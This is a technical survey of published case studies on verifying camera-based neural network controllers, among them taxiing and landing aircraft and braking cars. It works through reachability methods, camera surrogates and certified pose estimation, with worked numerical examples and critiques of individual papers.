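# Closed-loop verification of camera-based controllers: the published case studies

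## Camera, network and vehicle as one system

Closed-loop verification of a camera-based controller means trying to prove that a vehicle controlled from camera images stays safe over a period of time, or to find a specific case in which it does not. The controller contains at least one neural network, a function whose many parameters come from training on example images. The published case studies cover aircraft following the centerline of a runway or taxiway, aircraft approaching to land, cars keeping to their lane, and cars braking for an obstacle.

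In each case the vehicle's position determines what the camera records, the image determines the steering or braking, and that action changes the position from which the camera takes its next image. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, write one pass around this closed loop as a single equation. In slightly different letters it is

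$$s' = f(s,\; C(P(s, e))).$$

In the equation, the state $s$ holds the few numbers that describe the vehicle, such as its distance from the centerline and its heading. The surroundings $e$ are everything else that affects the image, including light, weather, tire marks and other vehicles. The camera $P$ turns $s$ and $e$ into an image, and the controller $C$ turns the image into a command. In the taxiing studies, $C$ has two parts: a perception network that estimates the state from the image, and an ordinary control law that computes a steering angle from the estimate. The vehicle dynamics $f$ are the equations of motion, which give $s'$, the state one control step later. Since $e$ can differ at every step, one starting state can lead to many runs.

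### The taxiing aircraft

One example recurs throughout this literature. An aircraft rolls along a runway at constant speed with a forward-facing camera on its right wing. The perception network estimates the cross-track error $p$, which is the sideways distance from the centerline in meters, and the heading error $\theta$, the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centerline. Writing the estimates as $\hat p$ and $\hat\theta$, the steering law is

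$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta,$$

where $\phi$ is the steering angle. An aircraft to one side of the line steers back toward it, and the second term reduces the turn as the nose comes round. Two equations then move the aircraft:

$$p_{k+1} = p_k + v\,\Delta t \sin\theta_k, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t \tan\phi_k.$$

Cai and colleagues set the speed $v$ to 5 m/s, the distance $L$ between the front and back wheels to 5 m, and the time step $\Delta t$ to 0.05 s. The controller runs once a second and holds its steering angle in between, so the aircraft moves through twenty time steps for each image.

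Take an aircraft 5 m off the centerline and parallel to it, and suppose for the moment that the network estimates both numbers exactly. The law gives $\phi = -0.74 \times 5 = -3.7°$, whose tangent is about −0.0647. Each update therefore turns the aircraft by 0.05 × 0.0647 = 0.00323 radians, or 0.185°, and twenty of them bring the heading error to −3.7°. The sideways motion starts from nothing, because $\sin 0 = 0$, and grows as the nose turns. Over the full second it adds up to 0.15 m, which leaves the aircraft at 4.85 m. Repeating the calculation gives the following run:

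| Time (s) | Cross-track error (m) | Heading error (°) | Steering angle for the next second (°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.0 | −3.70 |
| 1 | 4.85 | −3.7 | −1.96 |
| 2 | 4.44 | −5.7 | −0.80 |
| 4 | 3.35 | −6.5 | +0.39 |
| 8 | 1.46 | −4.0 | +0.70 |

By the fourth second the steering has changed sign and the aircraft is already straightening out, still more than 3 m from the line.

The calculation puts the angles in the steering law in degrees, although the sources are not uniform. Cai and colleagues print the law without units but give their heading ranges in degrees. If the law returned radians, an offset of 5 m would call for a steering angle of −3.7 radians, more than half a turn of the wheel. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, restate the same benchmark with the heading error in radians. Radians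 suit the sine in the equation of motion but not the gain of 0.44: a heading error of 10° would enter the law as 0.17 and shift its output by less than 0.08. An older control law for the same task also supports degrees. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, used a rudder command of 0.015 times the offset in meters plus 0.008 times the heading in degrees. The sign convention and scale differ, but the ratio of the heading gain to the offset gain is similar, at 0.53 in the older law and 0.59 in the later one.

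### Why checks on single images do not settle safety

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and tries either to prove that none of the inputs produces a forbidden output or to find one that does.

Suppose a toy network computes $y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For $x$ between −1 and 1, the output equals $|x|$ and so never exceeds 1. A verifier that bounds the two terms separately gets a range of 0 to 1 for each, and therefore 0 to 2 for $y$, which is correct but too loose to prove that $y$ stays below 1.5. If the verifier splits the input range at zero, one term vanishes on each half and the upper bound drops to 1, which completes the proof. Akinwande and colleagues describe the main families of tools: some propagate linear bounds through the layers, others encode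 each ReLU exactly with a yes-or-no variable, and complete verifiers combine bounds with repeated splitting. Every split creates more subproblems, so verifying large networks takes a lot of computation.

Verification of image networks usually checks local robustness, which means testing whether changing each pixel of one image by at most $\delta$ can change the network's output by more than $\epsilon$. The result may matter a good deal to whoever trains the network, but it does not establish that the aircraft stays on the runway. Julian and colleagues state that robustness alone cannot determine how large a disturbance the system can safely tolerate.

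The taxiing equations show that the effect of a wrong estimate depends on the estimates that follow it. Suppose that, in the run above, the network places the aircraft 5 m from the centerline but on the wrong side. The control law returns +3.7° instead of −3.7°, and after one second the aircraft is 5.15 m from the centerline and pointing 3.7° away from it. If the next estimate is right, the controller steers back and the error has little effect. If the network keeps placing the aircraft on the wrong side, at the right distance and with the right heading, the aircraft is more than 10 m from the centerline within eight seconds. A test on single images can find the error in both cases but cannot distinguish between them. The failures that Julian and colleagues found by disturbing simulated images took between 11 and 46 control steps to develop.

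Mistakes also change which images come next. An aircraft that drifts takes pictures from positions that may be rare in the network's training data. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, divided the width of the taxiway into five bands and measured how often a taxiing network identified the correct one. It did so for 84% of images from the central band, but for only 25% and 36% of images from the two outermost bands. They suggest that training mainly on centerline driving explains the difference. An average over a test set would not show that the network does worst where the aircraft is closest to leaving the taxiway.

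### The missing definition of a possible image

Nobody can write down the set of all images that the camera could record at each state. This rules out the direct approach to verifying the whole system, which is to run the verifier on every such image and follow the resulting commands through the equations of motion.

Cai and colleagues give the example of a specification for a driving camera that requires the network to recognize every image of a car 5 m ahead as a car 5 m ahead. A person can understand this requirement, but a verifier cannot check it until someone defines which pixel arrays count as such an image, and that depends on the model of the car, the weather, and whatever else is on the road. Knowing the state does not narrow down the possible images enough. On the runway, $p$ and $\theta$ leave out the distance the aircraft has already covered, so even in constant light a single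 state corresponds to a series of different images.

The set of all pixel arrays is easy to define but far too large. Even an image of 8 by 16 pixels with 256 shades of gray allows about $10^{308}$ arrays, almost all of them visual noise, for which a network may return any output. Images made by slightly changing existing photographs also form an easily defined set, but it is too small because it contains no shadow, puddle or junction that was missing from the photographs.

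Researchers therefore replace $P$ with a camera surrogate, a mathematical or learned model of the camera and the scene together. The surrogate can be a geometric model of the lens and the runway markings, which Cai and colleagues consider accurate but unsuited to complex scenes, or a second neural network that generates images from the state. Such a generator usually also takes a few latent variables as inputs, which represent the variation between images taken at the same state. The specification then covers every image that this generator can produce, which a verifier can handle. However, the proof applies only to the system with the surrogate in it, and Akinwande and colleagues say that no formal guarantee connects their surrogates to the cameras they replace.

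### Reachable sets and verdicts

With a surrogate in place the loop is an ordinary mathematical function, and the proof can deal with sets of states instead of single runs. The reachable set at step $k$ contains every state that the system can be in after $k$ steps, from any allowed start and under any allowed sequence of surroundings:

$$R_k = \{\text{the state } s_k \text{ reached from } s_0 \text{ under } e_0, \dots, e_{k-1} \;:\; s_0 \in I,\ e_i \in E\}.$$

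Here $I$ is the set of starting states and $E$ is the set of allowed surroundings. The surroundings can change at every step, so the definition includes sequences in which the lighting changes abruptly between frames. A proof that covers these sequences is stronger than necessary and therefore harder to obtain.

Safety over a bounded time means that none of the sets $R_0, R_1, \dots, R_k$ intersects the unsafe region $U$. For the aircraft, $U$ is the ground beyond the runway edge. For a braking car, it contains the states in which the distance to the obstacle is zero and the car is still moving. Akinwande and colleagues define the taxiing task over 320 updates of 0.05 s, so a proof over that window covers 16 seconds of taxiing and does not establish safety after that.

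The time limit can be removed if the set of possible states stops changing from one step to the next. Repeating the calculation then gives the same set, so every later state lies inside it too. Such a set is invariant, and if it and all the earlier sets avoid $U$, the system is safe for as long as the assumptions hold. When Cai and colleagues start the taxiing aircraft anywhere within 10 m of the centerline and 10° of its direction, the computed sets shrink until they stop changing. This shows that the aircraft ends up near the centerline, but not that it stays on the runway throughout, because an aircraft that starts at the 10 m edge pointing outward crosses the edge at once.

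Computing $R_k$ exactly is rarely feasible, so verification methods compute an over-approximation, a larger set that certainly contains $R_k$ but may also contain states that can never occur. The bound of 2 on the toy network was an over-approximation. If the larger set avoids the unsafe region, so does $R_k$, and the proof holds. If the larger set touches the unsafe region, the result is inconclusive, because the states that touch it may be among those that can never occur. Each step starts from the enlarged set of the previous step, so the excess tends to grow with time, and much of the technical work in this field goes into limiting it.

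Many of the studies divide the state space into a grid and give a verdict on each small box, or cell:

- *Proved*: the over-approximation from every state in the cell stays clear of the unsafe region.
- *Falsified*: a concrete start in the cell, with concrete surroundings, leads to a violation. This is a counterexample. Other states in the same cell may still be safe, as Akinwande and colleagues point out.
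- *Inconclusive*: the over-approximation touches the unsafe region, but no simulated run has reached it.

No number of simulation runs alone can move a cell into the first group, and an over-approximation alone cannot move one into the second. The verdicts apply to the real system only as far as the surrogate represents it accurately. A counterexample found with generated images may depend on an image that no real camera would take.

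Păsăreanu and colleagues instead compute the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within a given number of steps. Someone then has to judge whether that probability is acceptable.

### The networks called TaxiNet and their requirements

Several aircraft taxiing networks are called TaxiNet, so it is easy to attribute results to the wrong one. The original is an experimental network from Boeing. The version that Păsăreanu and colleagues analyzed has 24 layers and takes color images of 360 by 200 pixels. On 11,108 test images, its average error was 1.185 m in cross-track position and 7.86° in heading. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) also concerns Boeing's design, but its published figures come from a copy that the team's Berkeley members trained and from retrained versions of it.

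TinyTaxiNet is a much smaller network for the same task, and it takes grayscale images of 8 by 16 pixels. The format goes back to Julian and colleagues, who took pictures of an airport runway from the flight simulator X-Plane and cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose. They then divided the rest into 128 square boxes and replaced each box with the average of its 16 brightest pixels. They limited their network to 32 ReLUs, partly so that a verifier could handle it quickly. A proof about TinyTaxiNet therefore applies to a network designed for verification and does not transfer to Boeing's network. *VeriX* (2022), a work on explaining individual predictions, uses another network called "TaxiNet", which takes grayscale images of 27 by 54 pixels and estimates only the cross-track distance.

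The requirements differ as much as the networks. Fremont and colleagues test Boeing's main requirement, that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centerline. In many of their simulations the aircraft starts up to 8 m away, and in those they require it to come within 1.5 m in the first ten seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. Păsăreanu and colleagues require the aircraft to stay within 8 m of the centerline, because that is the edge of their taxiway, and to keep its heading error to at most 35°. For the small network, Julian and colleagues' search and Cai and colleagues' reachability analysis both use a limit of 10 m.

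An aircraft 5 m from the centerline therefore breaks the strictest of these rules but comfortably meets the other two. The run in the table above, which uses perfect estimates, would pass the ten-second version, since the aircraft is 1.46 m from the centerline after eight seconds. The distance limits alone are a poor basis for comparing the networks, because the studies also differ in their starting positions, the images they allow and the kind of result they report.

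Apart from taxiing, landing and braking are the two tasks with the most closely related methods. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) replace the camera on a landing aircraft with a model based on perspective geometry, which lets them convert questions about the closed loop into problems for an ordinary neural network verifier. Cai and colleagues, and later Akinwande and colleagues, study a car that must stop before reaching a stationary vehicle. The table compares these cases.

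| Vehicle and source | Stand-in for the camera | Method | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing aircraft, small network (Cai and colleagues) | Trained image generator | Reachable sets on a grid of cells | Proof of convergence to a region near the centerline |
| Taxiing aircraft, small network (Julian and colleagues) | Simulator images with bounded pixel changes | Search for the likeliest failing sequence | Counterexamples |
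| Taxiing aircraft, Boeing's design (Păsăreanu and colleagues) | Error frequencies measured on test images | Probabilistic model checking | Probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far |
| Taxiing aircraft, Boeing's design (Fremont and colleagues) | Flight simulator | Falsification, a directed search for failures | Counterexamples and their causes |
| Landing aircraft (Santa Cruz and Shoukry) | Geometric camera model | Robustness queries to a network verifier | Proof for the modeled scene |
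| Braking car (Cai and colleagues) | Trained image generator | Reachable sets over several joined steps | Cells proved, falsified or inconclusive |
| Braking car (Akinwande and colleagues) | Trained image generator, or a renderer whose latent variable is the height of the sun | Falsification, then forward and backward reachable sets | Cells proved, falsified or inconclusive |

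## Landing approaches verified with a geometric camera model

A geometric camera model suits landing approaches because the object that matters in the image is a flat rectangle of known size. The method grew out of work on LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser beams and measures how far each one travels before it hits something. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018) studied a robot that moves among straight walls, scans them with LiDAR, and uses a neural network to turn the measured distances into a movement command.

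### Walls and laser beams

When the walls are straight, the reading can be calculated from the robot's position with simple geometry. Suppose a wall runs along the line $x = 10$ m, and one beam leaves the robot at 60° to the shortest path to the wall. Since $\cos 60° = 1/2$, the robot measures $2(10 - x)$ meters, which is 12 m from $x = 4$, 10 m from $x = 5$ and 8 m from $x = 6$. Equal steps toward the wall change the reading by equal amounts, as long as the beam keeps hitting the same wall and the scanner does not turn. Sun and colleagues assume a scanner with a fixed heading.

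Near a corner, a small change in position can move a beam from one wall to another. The method therefore divides the floor plan into regions where each beam always hits the same wall, by drawing a line from every corner backwards along every beam direction. Within a region, each reading is exactly a linear function of position plus a constant. A floor plan with 12 corners and 8 beams gives 137 regions. With 298 beams it gives 142,487, which the program computed in 87 seconds.

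A solver then checks, for each pair of regions, whether the network can move the robot from one to the other in a single step. Sun and colleagues mark the regions that contain obstacles as unsafe, add every region from which the robot could enter an unsafe one, and repeat until there are no more regions to add. A robot that starts in any remaining region never hits an obstacle.

Analyzing the network takes far longer than dividing up the floor plan. For a network with three hidden layers and only 62 neurons, listing the possible on-off patterns of the ReLUs in one region took three and a half hours. Using that list, the solver checked a single transition in about a minute instead of exceeding the one-hour limit. The published experiments time these stages separately, and none takes a floor plan through every stage to a final safe set.

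### Why a camera is harder

A camera records the direction of an object and not its distance. In the pinhole model, which treats the lens as a single point, an object at sideways offset $X$ and distance $Z$ appears at

$$u = \frac{fX}{Z}$$

from the center of the image, where $f$ is the focal length.

*NNLander-VeriF* uses a 40 m wide runway and a 400 mm focal length. When the aircraft is on the centerline, each runway edge is 20 m to the side. From 1,000 m away, the near end of an edge appears 0.4 × 20 / 1,000 = 0.008 m, or 8 mm, from the center of the image. From 500 m, it appears 16 mm from the center. Linear interpolation would give 12 mm at 750 m, but the formula gives 10.7 mm. If 16 pixels spanned 32 mm of sensor, the difference would be two thirds of a pixel.

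The LiDAR formula also contains a division, but it divides by the cosine of a fixed angle, which is a constant, while the camera model divides by $Z$, which is part of the state. A ReLU network can only compute functions made of straight pieces. Many verifiers rely on this, because once they fix which ReLUs are on, everything that remains is linear. The curve $1/Z$ has no straight pieces, so no ReLU network can reproduce it exactly. Using more and shorter pieces would reduce the error, but the proof would also have to include an error term for the camera.

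### A camera built from ReLUs

Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid the error term by changing the numbers that describe the aircraft. They replace its distance, altitude, sideways offset and pitch (the angle of the nose) with the image positions of the two ends of a runway edge, $(\zeta_1, \zeta_2)$ for the near end and $(\zeta_3, \zeta_4)$ for the far end. They add a fifth number, $\zeta_5 = \zeta_1\zeta_4 - \zeta_2\zeta_3$, to supply a product that the next step uses and that a ReLU network cannot compute exactly either. They state that each aircraft state corresponds to exactly one set of these numbers but omit the proof.

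The division is now part of the equations of motion, which must describe how the runway's image changes as the aircraft flies. When the aircraft advances 2.5 m, the edge point shifts by 0.02 mm from 1,000 m away and by about 2 mm from 100 m away. The network verifier does not process this part of the calculation.

The last step is to draw the line between the two image points. For each pixel, the method compares signs to test whether the line crosses any of the pixel's four edges. A runway line crosses the edge from corner $A$ to corner $B$ if the ends of the runway line lie on opposite sides of the line through $A$ and $B$, and $A$ and $B$ lie on opposite sides of the runway line. Because the corner coordinates are fixed, the four quantities whose signs are compared are linear in $\zeta_1$ to $\zeta_5$.

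Two numbers $a$ and $b$ have the same sign exactly when $|a+b| - |a| - |b| = 0$. For 3 and 2 the expression is 5 − 3 − 2 = 0, and for 3 and −2 it is 1 − 3 − 2 = −4. An absolute value takes two ReLUs, as in the toy network of the previous section. A minimum combines the results for the four sides, and it can also be written with absolute values. The camera is therefore a ReLU network whose weights come from the pixel grid instead of from training.

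This network needs 68 ReLUs per pixel for each runway edge. The experiment uses 16 by 16 images, which require 17,408 ReLUs per edge and 34,816 for both. The controller, which Santa Cruz and Shoukry trained to imitate recorded landings, has two layers of 128 neurons. They join the two networks into one that maps $\zeta$ directly to a command, and the camera network accounts for more than 99% of the combined network's ReLUs.

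The paper claims that the camera network produces the same images as the pinhole camera, but the images differ as the line enters a pixel. The pinhole camera's pixel jumps from 0 to 1, whereas the network's pixel brightens gradually because a ReLU network is continuous.

The other qualification is that changing the pitch in the printed projection doesn't move the near end of the runway in the image, whereas with a real camera the whole image shifts. The projection rotates the runway's points about the near end and then adds the aircraft's coordinates without rotating them. From 1,000 m out and 1,000 m up, a camera tilted 45° downward has the near end of the runway at the center of its image, but the formula puts it 400 mm from the center. If the coordinates were measured along the camera's own axes, the projection would be right, but the equations of motion would be wrong because they treat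 the coordinates as altitude and distance.

### From regions to verifier queries

The aircraft in the experiment flies at a constant 25 m/s toward the runway, and the controller sets only the pitch rate $u$, once every 0.1 s. With distance $z$, altitude $y$ and pitch $\theta$, the model is

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + 2.5\cos\theta_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + 2.5\sin\theta_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + 0.1\,u_t.$$

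In these equations as printed, distance and altitude both increase when the pitch is positive. In the sample landing, however, both fall from 1,000 m to 5 m with a pitch that starts at 45° and ends at zero. The equations and the sample landing evidently use different sign conventions.

The partition covers three of the image coordinates, $\zeta_1$ to $\zeta_3$, each from 0 to 16. Dividing this space into cubes one unit wide gives $16^3 = 4{,}096$ regions. To verify the controller, Santa Cruz and Shoukry have to show that it behaves acceptably throughout each region. They split this into one question about flight and another about the network.

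The flight question uses the center of each region. The joined network gives a command there, and the equations of motion give the next state. Other states in the region start elsewhere and may receive other commands, so their next states differ. A growth bound on the dynamics limits the difference:

$$\text{distance after one step} \;\le\; \beta(\text{size of region}) + \gamma(\text{difference in command}).$$

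With the published constants, $\gamma$ is about 2.35 times the difference in command. A tight bound on how much a network's output varies over a region is hard to compute, and a loose one would make the analysis too pessimistic. The method therefore assumes a bound, $\mu$, on how much commands within a region differ from the command at its center, and builds a finite map of which regions can lead to which others. A logic solver then checks the safety requirement on that map for 20 steps. If the requirement holds, $\mu$ is increased and the check repeats. The largest $\mu$ that passes defines the allowable actions for each region, which are all commands within $\mu$ of the command at its center.

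Santa Cruz and Shoukry tried seven allowances between 0.1 and 1.1 and chose 1.1. Building and checking the map took 2,000 seconds for the smallest allowance and 7,000 for the largest. The command is a pitch rate in radians per second, so an allowance of 1.1 lets it differ from the central command by 63° per second in either direction, or 6.3° of pitch within one step. The requirement cannot be demanding if it can be met with this much variation in the command.

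A standard verifier query checks whether the joined network's output stays within 1.1 of its output at the region's center for every point in the region. The verifier PeregriNN needed 76 seconds per region on average, so all 4,096 regions would take about three and a half days. The published run times cover 100 random regions and regions 1 to 500, which is at most 15% of the total. Santa Cruz and Shoukry report that the network is safe and satisfies the requirement, and they list no region that failed. A failed query would have shown that the commands vary by more than the allowed 1.1, without providing a counterexample. The region would then be inconclusive, although their algorithm labels it unsafe.

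The requirement checked in *NNLander-VeriF* is narrow. The paper gives two examples of requirements the method could handle, that the aircraft eventually reaches the ground with level pitch and that it lands before the end of a 3,000 m runway, but the experiment checks neither. It checks that the aircraft avoids one unsafe condition, printed as a distance of 800 m, an altitude of 200 m and a pitch of 1 radian (57°). The twenty steps also cover only two seconds, in which the aircraft flies 50 m. *NNLander-VeriF* therefore shows how to turn a question about a camera-based loop into queries for an existing verifier, but it is much weaker evidence that this controller can land an aircraft.

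### A certified estimate of the aircraft's position

The images in *NNLander-VeriF* contain only the runway edges. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023), in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, allow other objects and stray pixels in the images. They also build an estimator that reports the aircraft's state with a guaranteed maximum error, instead of verifying a controller.

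They again divide the range of states into regions. For each region, they use an over-approximation of the camera network's output to compute a mask of all pixels that the runway could light up from any state in that region. Applying the mask to an image removes all other pixels. A second filter checks whether the remaining pixels form a line at an angle and position that the region allows. It uses the Hough transform, which describes a straight line by its angle and its distance from a corner of the image. The aircraft is in the region whose mask leaves a valid runway.

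The error bound follows from the size of that region. Regions have radius $\delta$ in image coordinates, so two points in the same region differ by at most $2\delta$ in each of the four coordinates, and the Euclidean distance between them is at most $4\delta$. Converting image coordinates back to the aircraft's state stretches distances by at most a factor $L_h$, the conversion's Lipschitz constant, so any state chosen from the region is within $4L_h\delta$ of the true one. A separately trained network estimates the state. The system uses this estimate if it lies in the region and otherwise substitutes the region's center. Santa Cruz and Shoukry call this a shield, because the network needs no verification of its own.

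The guarantee assumes that nothing else in the picture looks like a runway and that no stray pixel falls where the runway could appear from the aircraft's actual region. Smaller regions make the second assumption easier to satisfy because their masks are narrower, but they also require computing more masks.

The test used a laboratory runway 20 cm wide and 30 cm long. An event camera, which registers changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking full pictures, viewed it from 1.6 to 1.8 m away. Twenty-seven regions covered the chosen heights, distances and angles, and the masks took about nine hours to compute. Of the 1,320 recorded images, Santa Cruz and Shoukry give the error for two (0.078 and 0.045) and state that both are below the bound. With $\delta = 0.1$ the bound is 0.4 times $L_h$, but they report no value for $L_h$ with these results, so the margin cannot be calculated.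 A standard line detector without the masks found several false runway edges in one of the same images.

### Certified pose from known markings

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) extends the approach from two lines to any flat object made of polygons, such as a road sign or the painted markings at the start of a runway. The method also estimates the camera's full pose, meaning its position in three dimensions and its roll, pitch and yaw. The geometric generative model in the title is a renderer written as a network. It projects the corners of each polygon with the pinhole formula and fills in every pixel inside the polygon, and no part of it is trained.

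This model generates the images on which a second network, the encoder, learns to estimate the pose. The researchers then test the encoder at every point of a regular grid of poses and extend the result to the poses in between:

$$\text{error} \;\le\; (\delta + \eta)(L_{\text{dec}}L_{\text{enc}} + 1) + \epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest error on the grid and $\eta$ is the grid spacing. The constant $L_{\text{dec}}$ limits how fast the image can change with the pose, and $L_{\text{enc}}$ limits how fast the estimate can change with the image. The symbol $\delta$ is now the largest distance between two poses that produce the same image, which no estimator can tell apart. For the road sign, the spacing is 50 mm, the product of the constants is 0.1651, and the largest grid error is 375.4 mm. No two grid poses gave the same image, so $\delta$ is treated as zero. The bound on position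 is 50 × (1 + 0.1651) + 375.4 = 433.7 mm.

The derivation has a gap because no finite value of $L_{\text{dec}}$ is valid, including the value of 1 used in the experiments. Every pixel in the generated images is 0 or 1, so two different images differ by at least 1. If $L_{\text{dec}}$ were finite, any two sufficiently close poses would therefore produce the same image, and crossing the whole range of poses in small steps would never change it. This contradicts the result that all grid images differ.

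A looser bound on position still holds if the published encoder constant is right. Even a change in all 307,200 pixels would then move the estimate by at most 0.1651 × √307,200, or about 92 mm, which raises the bound for the sign from 434 to 517 mm. By the same calculation, the bound on the angles grows by 92°, which makes it useless.

The table gives the bounds as published by Santa Cruz and colleagues. For comparison, the last column gives the largest possible error for an estimator that ignores the image and always outputs the middle of the allowed range.

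| Target | Camera distance | Largest error on the grid | Certified bound | Always answering the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road sign | 0.35–1.5 m | 375 mm, 16.0° | 434 mm, 21.8° | 816 mm, 45° |
| Runway markings (30 by 10 cm model) | 1.2–4 m | 1,963 mm, 24.5° | 2,033 mm, 31.5° | 1,637 mm, 20° |

The certificate is informative for the sign, but for the runway markings it guarantees less accuracy than the fixed answer achieves. Typical performance is much better, with a median position error of 128 mm for the runway, but the certificate has to cover the worst pose.

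Santa Cruz and colleagues also ran five classical methods that compute the pose from matched points. On the sign, the encoder produced an estimate for every test pose, and its rotation error never exceeded 11.5°. Four of the classical methods found an acceptable pose in 70 to 86% of cases, and their orientation errors sometimes reached 66° or more because the sign looks nearly the same after a third of a turn. When they succeeded, they were usually far more accurate in position. The best had a median error of 3.7 mm, compared with 57 mm for the encoder. The encoder's training range excludes the ambiguous orientations, which explains part of its advantage.

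### How the error bound enters the loop

A guaranteed maximum error $r$ makes it possible to take the image out of the closed loop altogether. If $K$ is the ordinary control law that acts on the estimate, the next reachable set is

$$R_{k+1} = \{\, f(s,\; K(s + e)) \;:\; s \in R_k,\ \|e\| \le r \,\}.$$

A perception contract is a bound on the perception network's error $e$ that the rest of a proof assumes. The error can take any value within this bound at every step. With the taxiing law from the previous section, an error of up to 1 m in position and 1° in heading would make the steering angle uncertain by 0.74 + 0.44 = 1.18° in either direction, and the reachable set would have to include every resulting position.

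Neither estimator study carries out this calculation. The 2023 experiment has no vehicle dynamics, and Santa Cruz and colleagues certify each image separately. They propose passing the set of possible poses to a filter that combines images over time. For example, if the equations of motion put an aircraft between 950 and 1,000 m from the runway and the image puts it between 970 and 1,030 m, the filter can narrow the range to 970 to 1,000 m. They leave the analysis of such a filter to future work, including what happens while the markings are out of view.

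### Texture, light, weather and occlusion

*NNLander-VeriF* models the runway as polygons with no asphalt texture, tire marks or shadows, so it looks the same at noon, at dusk and in fog. Santa Cruz and Shoukry defend this simplification by comparing it with learned camera surrogates, which researchers can only test on samples. With a geometric model, researchers can at least inspect how it relates to the camera. Santa Cruz and Shoukry concede that realistic scenes may not fit a model made of straight pieces, that the method cannot handle image noise, and that it requires more computation as the number of pixels grows.

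The 2023 estimator partly answers the objection because it tolerates clutter away from the runway. But it models the image as the runway plus other objects, so it doesn't account for an object in front of the runway, which removes runway pixels instead of adding other pixels. Santa Cruz and colleagues instead allow up to $n$ pixels to be wrong in any pattern, including a cluster along the edge of the markings, and the error bound grows by $L_{\text{enc}}\sqrt{n}$. For the road sign, errors in 1% of the pixels add about 9 mm to the bound. They state that a large occluding object or a general change in lighting exceeds the pixel limit and voids the guarantee.

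The budget applies to a black-and-white image in which the markings are already separate from the background. In the event-camera test, ordinary image processing produced that image by averaging frames, applying a brightness threshold and discarding small specks. Most effects of texture, light and weather enter at this stage, and the certificate does not cover how well the processing works. Including these effects in the proof requires either a full-scene renderer that accepts sets of camera positions or an error bound for a learned detector of runway keypoints, and other groups have pursued both.

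## Proofs that pass sets of camera positions through a renderer

A renderer is a program that computes an image from a three-dimensional model of a scene and the position of a camera. The scene can contain houses, trees and obstacles, which the runway models of the previous section leave out. An ordinary renderer takes one camera position at a time, but a reachable set contains infinitely many. A proof therefore needs bounds on every pixel that hold for all positions in the set. A network verifier can use these bounds to work out which commands are possible, and the equations of motion then give the next set of positions.

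### One pixel and a moving camera

Suppose each pixel of a camera covers 10 cm at a distance of 10 m, so that pixel 2 covers the strip from 20 to 30 cm to the right of the camera and pixel 3 covers the strip from 30 to 40 cm. A black post stands 10 m ahead in front of a white wall, with its edges 31 and 41 cm to the right. The renderer moves each edge to the left border of the pixel that contains it, so the post fills pixel 3 exactly.

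Now the camera moves up to 2 cm to the right. For the first centimeter, the edges stay in pixels 3 and 4 and the image does not change. After that, the edges lie in pixels 2 and 3, so the post fills pixel 2 instead of pixel 3. If black is 0 and white is 255, pixel 3 jumps from 0 to 255 and pixel 2 from 255 to 0.

A verifier can describe these two images by listing each with the positions that produce it, or by giving each of the two pixels the range 0 to 255. The ranges are quicker to compute, but they also allow an image in which both pixels are white and the post is missing. Given that image, a network that steers around the post might drive straight ahead, and the verifier would have to treat this command as possible.

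### Regions where the image stays the same

*Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, 2023) lists the camera's possible images exactly. It models a drone that follows a road through a scene made of colored triangles. The method divides space into image-invariant regions, each a set of positions from which the camera records the same image.

A triangle's corner with sideways coordinate $X$ falls in pixel column $a$ when

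$$a \;\le\; \frac{f\,(X - x)}{w\,d} \;<\; a + 1,$$

where $x$ is the camera's sideways coordinate, $d$ is the distance to the corner along the viewing direction, $f$ is the focal length and $w$ is the width of a pixel. Multiplying by $wd$ leaves conditions that are linear in the camera's position. The division by distance, which made Santa Cruz and Shoukry change coordinates, therefore causes no difficulty here. The conditions for all the corners, together with similar ones for triangles that extend beyond the picture, define a region with flat sides. This works because the modeled camera always faces the same way. When the drone turns left, it moves diagonally without rotating.

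To divide a set of positions into regions, a solver picks one position, and the program renders the image from there and computes the region around it. The solver then picks a position outside the regions found so far, and this repeats until the regions cover the set. The network runs once per region on an ordinary image, so its size and structure hardly matter. Its command (left, straight or right) shifts the whole region. The program checks whether the region hits a triangle during the move, then divides the shifted region the same way. Every command moves the drone forward by at least a fixed amount, so the search must end. It uses no over-approximation, and its result is either a proof for every start or a genuine counterexample.

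The number of regions makes this difficult. The drone's camera has 49 by 49 pixels, each of which covers about 15 by 11 cm at a distance of 10 m. If the camera can be anywhere in a cube 1 cm wide, a corner in the scene at that distance has about a 7% chance of crossing into another pixel column and a 9% chance of crossing into another row. A hundred scattered corners would cut the cube about 7 times in one direction and 9 times in the other. That makes about 80 regions before the drone has moved, and each can split again at the next step.

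A second version of the algorithm groups the regions that lead to the same command and moves the smallest convex shape that contains them. This shape can include unreachable positions, so when it hits an obstacle, the algorithm traces the collision back to check whether an actual starting position leads to it.

Habeeb and colleagues tested both versions on 18 combinations of scene and starting region, most of them with a 1 cm starting cube and about 9.5 m to fly. Within 30 minutes, the exact version proved two cases safe and found collisions in seven, but ran out of time on the other nine. The grouped version found 11 of the 18 cases safe and the other 7 unsafe, taking from 32 seconds to about 45 minutes per case. In the scene with the most triangles (286), the solver could not handle one of the starting cubes whole, so the proof covers only a quarter of that cube's volume.

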